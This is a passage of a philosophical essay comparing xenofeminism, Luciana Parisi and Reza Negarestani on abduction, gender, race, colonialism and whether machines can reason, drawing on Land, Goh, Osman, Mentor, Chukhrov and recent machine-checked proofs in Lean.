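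"Abduction" is partly a pun on Peirce's term for guessing at an explanation. Majaca and Parisi think surveillance systems rely on deduction and induction, and so treat the unknown mainly as a threat. Suppose a man switches off his phone every Friday evening, and a program that looks for unusual patterns flags him. Someone reasoning abductively asks what would explain the silence and might guess that he keeps the Sabbath, an idea that was not in the phone records.

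Majaca and Parisi hope that abduction can support a "non-paranoid imagination". But conspiracy theorists are also very good at inventing explanations for puzzling facts. Majaca and Parisi themselves describe a paranoid public that believes in a secret code and guesses at it from "cues and proxies". A guess is non-paranoid when the person making it is willing to test it and drop it, and that requires deduction and induction as well as abduction. Majaca and Parisi place all three on one continuum, so they could accept this point, but it makes abduction less of an alternative to the reasoning they criticize.

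Majaca and Parisi are right to distrust the way some critics of surveillance celebrate errors as a form of resistance. They argue that the system treats such resistance as one more anomaly, with no consistent agent behind it, and that faults are normal in such systems anyway. A facial-recognition camera that misreads one painted face can still work perfectly well for its owner. In a note, they cite Neo, the hero of the *Matrix* films, who is both a novelty and an error, and ask whether the error is fatal to the system or was expected. Their argument usefully corrects Parisi's 2015 essay, which heavily emphasized randomness, because politics needs an aim and a random failure has none.

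### Must intelligence remain gendered?

Laboria Cuboniks call xenofeminism "gender-abolitionist", while Parisi writes in *Instrumentality or the Time of Inhuman Thinking* that the vision of future intelligence "must remain gendered". These statements contradict each other if taken as slogans.

Parisi draws on the French philosopher Jean-François Lyotard, who asked how thought could survive the death of the sun. Thought would need hardware that did not depend on conditions on Earth, so it would have to do without human bodies. In Parisi's account, Lyotard held that thinking takes more than combining symbols according to rules. It also means holding back the familiar answer and waiting for a new rule to appear, which is uncomfortable, because "we are comfortable in what's already thought". A machine that only stored and recombined its memories would never have that discomfort.

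Parisi takes from Lyotard the demand that a thinking machine be able to move beyond its own memory. Parisi also reads Lyotard as suggesting that sexual difference is a kind of unconscious body that shapes thought. Parisi thinks machines can have such a body, made of information rather than biological matter. An intelligence that "remains gendered" would expose modernity's hidden assumptions about sex. Parisi argues against a posthumanism that merges people with machines and then treats gender, race and class as over.

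A bank could train a program on its old loan decisions after deleting every applicant's sex. Though it would seem gender-neutral, the program might still favour men, because job titles and career breaks carry much of the same information.

On this reading, Parisi agrees with the manifesto. Laboria Cuboniks want the traits that people now call masculine or feminine to stop determining who has power. They don't want to remove the traits themselves, and they write "Let a hundred sexes bloom!" *New Vectors* adds that nobody should fix the list of legitimate genders in advance. Anyone who wants a bank to treat women fairly first has to identify gender in its records.

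Parisi and Laboria Cuboniks still disagree about reason. Laboria Cuboniks deny that there is a feminine or a masculine rationality, and call science "not an expression but a suspension of gender". They would presumably expect reasoning to bear no mark of gender if gender no longer affected who holds power. Parisi's "must" suggests that the mark would remain, but she gives little argument for this. She makes a reasonable case that thought has a history that thinkers can't fully see, but doesn't explain why sex has to be part of that history for every possible intelligence. The manifesto's position is better, as long as readers remember its warning that people often mistake the male for the sexless.

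### Who may claim the alien?

At the Berlin launch, somebody asked about the "xeno" in xenofeminism and its closeness to xenophobia. Goh recalls the collective answering awkwardly that some of them were queer, trans or mothers, and that all of them were white and from the global North. Goh's main objection is to the manifesto's "We are all alienated", which treats very unequal conditions as the same. The Martinican poet Aimé Césaire said of the Négritude movement, "Our struggle was a struggle against alienation". People whom slavery and colonial rule had denied recognition as human had little reason to seek more alienation.

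The collective's best reply is that the word has more than one meaning. In *New Vectors*, Laboria Cuboniks explain that the Greek *xenos* could mean an outsider, a stranger who might be an enemy, or a guest to whom one owed hospitality. They use it to mean openness to the unfamiliar, not exclusion. This clears up the confusion but leaves the inequality that Goh describes, because migrants whom the law classes as aliens cannot give up that status the way a philosopher can give up estrangement as a method.

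Goh overlooks that the manifesto's argument against natural authority applies to race as directly as it does to sex, since defenders of slavery also appealed to nature. But refuting such appeals doesn't return land or wages, and the manifesto says much less about returning them than about hormones.

Goh also connects xenofeminism with Land because he used "xeno" constantly in the 1990s and later ran a blog at xenosystems.net. A shared prefix is a weak reason to associate the two. Butler's *Xenogenesis* novels came out in the late 1980s, before the essay of Land's that Goh cites, and Eshun sees them as a forerunner of the manifesto's hostility to nature.

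The manifesto's wording on race varies between copies. The copy Glass Bead published promises a politics for every human "regardless of race", while the excerpt on a co-author's website has "cutting across race". A copy of *Xenofeminism* (2015) in an online archive, filed under July of that year, already has "cutting across", but somebody may have updated the file later, so the date of the change is uncertain. The new phrase is better because it suggests that a movement has to work through racial divisions, whereas "regardless of race" suggests that it can ignore race. Goh's objection still applies, because it concerns how much the manifesto analyses race.

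Heft (2021), in *Xenofeminism*, defends the manifesto as a deliberately broad platform and denies that embracing alienation misreads Marx or entrenches oppression. Breadth is a fair defence against the charge that the manifesto leaves things out, since others can add them. But Heft admits not having space to respond properly to critics who say that attempts to move beyond the human retain old ideas of race. Their worry is close to Goh's.

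### Master or slave

Goh's last example is an interview with Lucca Fraser, one of the six authors. The Black feminist poet Audre Lorde had written in an essay that the master's tools will never dismantle the master's house. Fraser was asked whether they could and said yes, "literally and figuratively". Two years after Goh's article, Parisi used the same essay to criticize the xenofeminists by name in an exchange with the philosopher Denise Ferreira da Silva.

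In Parisi and Ferreira da Silva (2021), *Black Feminist Tools, Critique, and Techno-poethics*, Parisi describes two common views of technology. In the first, algorithms are a new master that has taken over human reason. In the second, technology is a tool that people can turn against its owners. Parisi assigns accelerationism and xenofeminism to the second view. She thinks both views keep the old relation of master and slave, and differ only in which part the machine plays. Both also keep the myth of Prometheus, in which Man frees himself through something that serves him.

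Parisi supports this with the work of Louis Chude-Sokei, who studies race and technology. Nineteenth-century racial theorists compared Black slaves to machines, and held that both could imitate and carry out tasks but not originate ideas. People now say much the same about artificial intelligence. Parisi concludes that critics who dismiss machine thinking as mindless are repeating a racial distinction.

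The history shows how convenient such a dismissal can be for an owner. The theorists were wrong about slaves because slaves were people who could think, but comparing machines to slaves can't settle whether machines think. The comparison can also hide people who are still working. *Why the Sex Robot Becomes the Killer Robot* argues that machines that replace human labour still harm people, and that admirers of technology prefer not to see this harm.

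Parisi's own view had shifted by then. In 2016 Majaca and Parisi called Lilith a "Promethean woman" and spoke of "repurposing" alien reasoning for new ends. By 2021 Parisi was criticizing both Prometheus and repurposing, but still took Butler as a model. Ferreira da Silva seems sympathetic but warns that modern thought's dichotomies can return after an attack on them, so the attack has to continue.

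The criticism that xenofeminism treats technology as a tool is partly fair. Laboria Cuboniks do speak of deploying and redeploying technologies. But they also say that technology and culture shape each other in ways nobody can fully predict, which doesn't fit the idea of a tool that simply does what its users want. Parisi's alternative, "techno-poethics", would start from what machines do that their makers did not intend, using unorthodox models of computation. Parisi names several of these models, including constructivism and interactive language, but doesn't say what anybody would build with them. A telemedical abortion clinic may not challenge the idea of technology as a tool, but it would clearly help people seeking abortions.

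## Negarestani's inhumanism and Parisi on what counts as reasoning

Laboria Cuboniks refuse to leave reason to the people who already control it, but they write little in their manifesto about what reason is. The Iranian philosopher Reza Negarestani, who helped organize the conference where the collective met, has a detailed account of reasoning as something people do together by holding one another to rules. He thinks a machine could join in. Parisi also thinks machines can reason, but she looks for their reasoning in the computation itself.

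### Being human as a commitment

In *The Labor of the Inhuman, Part I*, Negarestani (2014) starts by separating sentience from sapience. A sentient creature feels things and responds to them, while a sapient one also understands that some responses are correct and others mistaken. Responding reliably is not enough for sapience. A smoke alarm detects smoke better than most people do, but it can't give reasons for its response. People can ask each other for reasons and withdraw a claim when the reasons turn out to be bad. Following the American philosophers Wilfrid Sellars and Robert Brandom, Negarestani calls this the game of giving and asking for reasons, and being able to take part in it is what makes someone human in the sense that matters to him. No outside authority settles disputes, so participants have to correct one another, and they can also correct the rules.

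He then asks what a commitment involves. Suppose a woman promises to look after a friend's dog for a month. She has also committed to feeding it and to cancelling her weekend away, whether or not she thought of these things when she promised. If the dog turns out to be diabetic, she will have to learn to give injections. Somebody who made the promise and refused everything that followed from it would not have promised anything. Negarestani holds that a commitment to humanity works the same way. People who make it have to keep asking what else it requires, and they may need abilities they don't yet have.

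People can't work out all the consequences of being human in advance. Negarestani describes the inference they use as abductive, in Peirce's sense, and as non-monotonic, which means new information can overturn a conclusion that was reasonable before. For example, if the library opens on Mondays and today is Monday, we conclude that it is open, until we learn that today is a public holiday. People who keep drawing out the consequences of being human may therefore reach a picture of humanity that nobody started with. Negarestani borrows Michel Foucault's image of man as a face drawn in sand at the edge of the sea, and makes reason the wave that erases it. He calls this process inhumanism, and regards it as humanism carried through to its consequences.

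Negarestani (2014), in *The Labor of the Inhuman, Part II*, adds that reason is autonomous. It has social and biological origins, but only reasons can show that a piece of reasoning is wrong. A brain scan might explain why a man believes his neighbour is a spy, but showing that the belief is mistaken requires evidence about the neighbour. Negarestani concludes that nothing outside reason can limit how far reason revises the human, and that reason follows a programme "over which human has no hold".

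Negarestani goes too far in making constant revision part of the definition of a commitment to humanity. A duty to examine a commitment is not a duty to change it, because the examination may confirm it. People have argued about the prohibition of torture many times, for example, and the better arguments have left it unchanged. His premises support only the weaker claim that no picture of humanity is exempt from questioning, though this is enough to rule out appeals to a fixed human nature.

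### The break with Land

Negarestani was once much closer to Land. Le, in *Spirit in the Crypt*, describes Negarestani's first book, *Cyclonopedia* (2008), as written under the influence of Land's nihilism. By 2014 Negarestani was praising Srnicek and Williams's manifesto as a Marxist project that was updating its commitments. In *Rational Inhumanism Vs Landian Anti-Philosophy* (2025), he now distinguishes two ideas of the inhuman. Land's inhuman comes from outside, as a future that arrives whatever people think of it, while Negarestani's is people's capacity to revise themselves.

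Negarestani's main objection is that Land treats selection as justification. In Land's account, competition keeps whatever works, so success needs no further defence. He replies that winning doesn't show that the winner deserved to win, or even why it won. If every bank that survived a crisis had a marble lobby, it would not follow that the marble saved them. Even if competition did select for intelligence, people could still ask whether the result was good. They couldn't answer this from market prices, which reflect power and scarcity as well as what people have reason to want.

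Negarestani also attacks an argument about Pythia, Land's name for a runaway machine intelligence. Land reasons that if everything we consistently want leads through Pythia, then Pythia is what we really want. Negarestani answers that a writer needs oxygen to write, but does not therefore want oxygen rather than writing. This is a good reply because Land's argument depends on confusing a means with an end.

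Osman (2022), in *Reza Negarestani*, summarizes Le's defense of Land, which uses the example of Bitcoin. The network reaches a reliable result without anybody having to justify a claim. This is a counterexample to the idea that only argument can settle a question. But somebody had to judge that spending the same coin twice counts as cheating before the network could prevent it.

None of this refutes Land's forecast, since systems that never justify themselves may still win. Negarestani accepts that larger processes carry people along, and denies only that this gives anyone a reason to approve. The text is deliberately polemical, and its comparison with L. Ron Hubbard, the founder of Scientology, adds nothing to the argument about selection.

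### Machines in the space of reasons

Negarestani objects to Land's position, but not to intelligent machines. He thinks reasoning breaks down into simpler abilities that are not themselves reasoning, much as long division breaks down into multiplication and subtraction, so a machine with these abilities in the right arrangement would reason. In *The Inhuman*, a short summary of the 2014 essay, he calls the title of human "a transferable entitlement", open to any animal or machine that can make judgements and take responsibility for them. He holds that people who create such a being must respect its freedom, because anything else would be slavery. In the same piece, he mentions that he now has objections to the 2014 essay.

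Infants and people with severe dementia cannot give reasons, so they seem to lack the entitlement if it depends on that ability. If other people may grant it to them anyway, ability is not the only ground for it, and Negarestani needs a further principle.

In *Intelligence and Spirit* (2018), Negarestani develops a theory of artificial general intelligence, a machine whose capacities would at least equal our own. "Spirit" translates Hegel's *Geist*, which Negarestani understands as a community of rational agents. Mentor (2025), in *Objeto alien, extração infinita*, explains that such an intelligence would need a collective language, shared norms and a social life, and that Negarestani dismisses a superintelligence without them as a myth. A mind that had always been alone, for example, would have nobody to tell it that it had misused a word, so it would have trouble distinguishing being right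 from seeming right to itself. In Mentor's account, a machine would reach self-awareness gradually, by imagining situations it had not met and using them to test and adjust how it works.

Language models did not follow this route but learned from text that human communities had already written, and they can now offer reasons for almost anything. *A Darkness unto Itself*, a response in Triple Ampersand, accepts that the book's picture of development no longer fits contemporary AI, which can become more capable without becoming rational in Negarestani's sense. It still keeps the book's account as a criterion of rational agency. A system that defends a claim in one conversation and its opposite in the next does not meet that criterion, because it gives reasons without committing itself to either claim.

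### What Parisi finds in a proof

Parisi and Negarestani, who have consecutive chapters in the 2015 collection *Alleys of Your Mind*, both think that reason is artificial, that its rules can change and that it does not belong to humans. Both also rely on abduction and explain knowledge of facts through practical know-how. But Parisi (2019), in *Media Ontology and Transcendental Instrumentality*, looks for reasoning in what an automatic procedure does when its rules have not settled the result. Parisi does not cite Negarestani there, so the disagreement is an inference from comparing their texts.

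Parisi models reasoning on mathematical proof. In classical logic, every statement is either true or false, whether or not anyone can tell which. For example, a hundred sevens in a row either occur somewhere in the digits of pi or they don't. The Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer rejected this view and held that a statement is true only when somebody has a proof of it. He would not assert that the sevens either occur or don't unless he had a way to prove one or the other. Parisi concludes that proving takes time and that the outcome is open until the proof is finished.

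Parisi adds to this the American pragmatist John Dewey's view that inquiry begins in doubt and can change its original aims. If computers inquire in this way, they could generate aims that nobody gave them.

Parisi's examples are artworks. In *Cat or Human* (2013), the artists Shinseungback Kimyonghun used cat-face detection software to find human faces, and human-face detection software to find cats. Parisi treats the misrecognition as part of the machine's reasoning and thinks that such systems invent new categories. Parisi is right to ask how to distinguish invention from the reproduction of what a machine already knows, but the artworks don't show how to do so.

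Negarestani's theory suggests that software has a new concept of its own only if it can treat some of its own uses of that concept as wrong. A detector that marks a woman's face as a cat can't do this, though it has made a mistake by the standards of people who know what cats are. Negarestani writes against Land that a mechanism can generate outcomes but "cannot, by itself, authorize them". The same objection applies to Parisi, because novelty justifies a result no better than survival does. Parisi could reply that Dewey's inquirers compare suggestions and reject some of them, so a procedure need not accept every accident. But rejecting a suggestion requires a standard, so Parisi would then need something like Negarestani's norms.

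Parisi's *Xeno-Patterning* (2019) gives the same idea a more political form. Parisi opposes the image of a "master pattern", an automated system that already knows everything, and argues that trial and error in machine prediction constantly works against it from within. The example is Mary, the heroine of Octavia Butler's *Mind of My Mind* (1977), a novel Parisi takes up again in e-flux's *Golemology, Machines of Flight, and SF Capital*. An immortal being has bred Mary as part of a long project to create telepaths. She links the telepaths in a mental pattern he did not plan, which gives her the power to kill him. But Mary replaces him as master, holding the others in her pattern whether they like it or not, and they go on to control the minds of ordinary people.

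In *Recursive philosophy and negative machines*, Parisi (2022) offers a possible answer to the demand for standards. Parisi argues that philosophers have modelled decision-making on a master who decides and a servant who carries out the decision, and connects this model with colonial slavery. Parisi draws on the film *Get Out* (2017), in which rich white people have their brains transplanted into the bodies of Black captives, whose own minds survive as helpless spectators. A philosopher who counts machines as reasoners only on human terms might similarly be treating them as bodies for human thought. Parisi wants both philosophy and automation to change the principles by which they determine themselves, and so make room for "machine propositions".

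Negarestani could not give up self-determination, because that is what he means by reason. He shares the worry about slavery, but his remedy works only for machines that people can recognize as responsible. If a machine reasoned in a way nobody recognized, he would still treat it as a tool. Parisi sees this danger more clearly, but does not explain how to tell such a machine from a faulty one.

Mathematical results from 2026 can help test this dispute, though Parisi and Negarestani wrote these works earlier, so applying the results to them is an inference. The Xena Project (November 2026), in "...and the proof is checked in Lean", reports that about 45% of the papers in OpenAI's October release, all by an unreleased model, came with proof code that a computer can check. Lean is a program that checks whether each step of a proof follows from the axioms by fixed rules. No algorithm can decide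 whether every mathematical statement has a proof, so the search for a proof can be open in roughly the way Parisi describes. Checking a finished proof, however, is mechanical, and it distinguishes a proof from a lucky guess. This supports Negarestani's view that a result needs a public standard, but it weakens his demand for a community, because the model produced valid reasons without first becoming a recognized member of one. He could answer that the model learned from human mathematics, and that following rules is less than acknowledging them. The proofs also don't show a machine choosing its own ends, since the model had been given about 4,000 problems, as Zvi Mowshowitz reports in "New Math from OpenAI" (October 2026). Lean also cannot check whether a formal statement captures the question mathematicians meant to ask, so people still have to judge that.

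### Norm against indeterminacy

Mentor compares Parisi and Negarestani directly and sees a conflict between norm and indeterminacy. In his reading, Negarestani wants artificial minds to join a stable rational community, while Parisi wants them to develop logics that no existing standard can contain. He thinks Negarestani's universal reason may preserve old exclusions, and that Parisi's incomputability may remain an abstraction with no effect on the systems people use.

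This contrast is too simple. In the 2015 essay, Parisi says that the incomputable is not opposed to reason, and much of the essay on instrumentality concerns how inquiry confirms or discards a result. Mentor lists neither essay in the references, which include two others by Parisi from 2019. Negarestani denies that reasoning has to end in agreement, and calls its effect on humanity's picture of itself a catastrophe. Both therefore expect rules to produce surprising results, but they differ over when such a result counts as reasoning. Negarestani requires that people can challenge it and get an answer, whereas for Parisi it can be enough that the procedure has gone beyond its original instructions.

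Mentor's contrast fits Parisi's political writing better. He describes work in which Parisi and Ezekiel Dixon-Román argue that algorithms have colonial hierarchies built into their logic and repeat them whenever they run. According to Mentor, Parisi hopes that incomputability can break this repetition. But unpredictability does not make a decision fair. A court that replaced a biased risk score with a coin toss would stop repeating the old categories but would still jail people for no good reason, and anyone who objects to that is appealing to a norm.

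### Whose norms?

In 2014 Negarestani had little patience with people who ask whose norms these are, and he mocked the stock response of asking "who is 'us'?" whenever somebody says "us". Osman, writing from the University of Brasília, gives the question more substance by arguing that *Intelligence and Spirit* presents a European Enlightenment project as if it belonged to no particular place, then expects everybody else to loosen their ties to land and ethnicity to join. Colonies supplied much of the labour, land and metal that paid for Europe's rise, so Osman does not accept that the origins of this idea of reason are irrelevant. Osman also denies that decolonial thinkers simply want to return to tradition, and asks Negarestani to name the systems of thought he considers irrational.

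Negarestani responds in passages that Osman quotes. He distinguishes the practice of reasoning from social practices in general, and argues that capitalism can distort social relations without corrupting reason, because otherwise the critics' own claims would be "arbitrary". He also holds that philosophy begins with "the equality of all minds", and warns against a Western habit of treating other peoples as noble savages. Mentor adds that, for Negarestani, reason develops only by confronting its limits and accepting revisions from other traditions.

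The point about criticism is strong. Osman gives reasons for the account of colonial extraction, and that account would lose its force if it held only in Brasília. But the equality of minds does not give people an equal say over what counts as a reason. Suppose a community claims land on the strength of its oral history, and a court accepts only written deeds. The judges give and ask for reasons, but they have already excluded the community's best evidence. By Negarestani's principles they should be open to revising the rule, but the community would still have to argue for the change before judges who don't accept its evidence.

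Negarestani conceded in 2014 that rationalism cannot replace a political project, and in 2025 he calls for institutions whose decisions people can challenge and repair. That is the right direction, although he still has to explain who would run these institutions. In a passage Osman quotes, he also calls anyone who supports an ideology of mistrust towards intelligence "a slave-trader masquerading as a mouthpiece of emancipation", which is a poor choice of insult in an argument about colonialism.

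### Can a function doubt?

In *The philosophical disability of reason*, an article in *Radical Philosophy*, Keti Chukhrov objects that Parisi and Negarestani both search the human mind for a non-human function that has no continuity with experience, history or mortality. Negarestani complains that modern philosophers keep discovering disabilities in thought, but Chukhrov thinks doubt about the powers of reason created philosophy. Chukhrov contrasts both with the Soviet philosopher Evald Ilyenkov. While others in the Soviet Union were presenting cybernetics as the new philosophy, Ilyenkov argued that algorithms could not reproduce reason.

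Chukhrov's objection is overstated against Negarestani, because he makes reason depend on language and on a community with a history. Parisi puts doubt at the centre of the essay on instrumentality, but equates the machine's doubt with degrees of randomness when discussing Fito Segrera's *1 & N Chairs* (2017), an installation whose software keeps reinterpreting the image of a chair. The objection is much stronger against this view of doubt. Unlike a random-number generator, a woman who doubts her diagnosis has a reason to seek a second opinion and something to lose if she is wrong.

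Negarestani could reply that having something to lose affects reasoning only by changing what a thinker does, such as making it check again, and that a machine can check again too. This reply is fair for checking but weaker for ends, because a thinker to whom nothing mattered would have no reason to prefer one end to another. Negarestani himself wrote in 2025 that an AI model projects futures that it "cannot want". If having ends requires wanting something, a machine could follow every norm he asks for and be as unpredictable as Parisi hopes, but still have no ends of its own.
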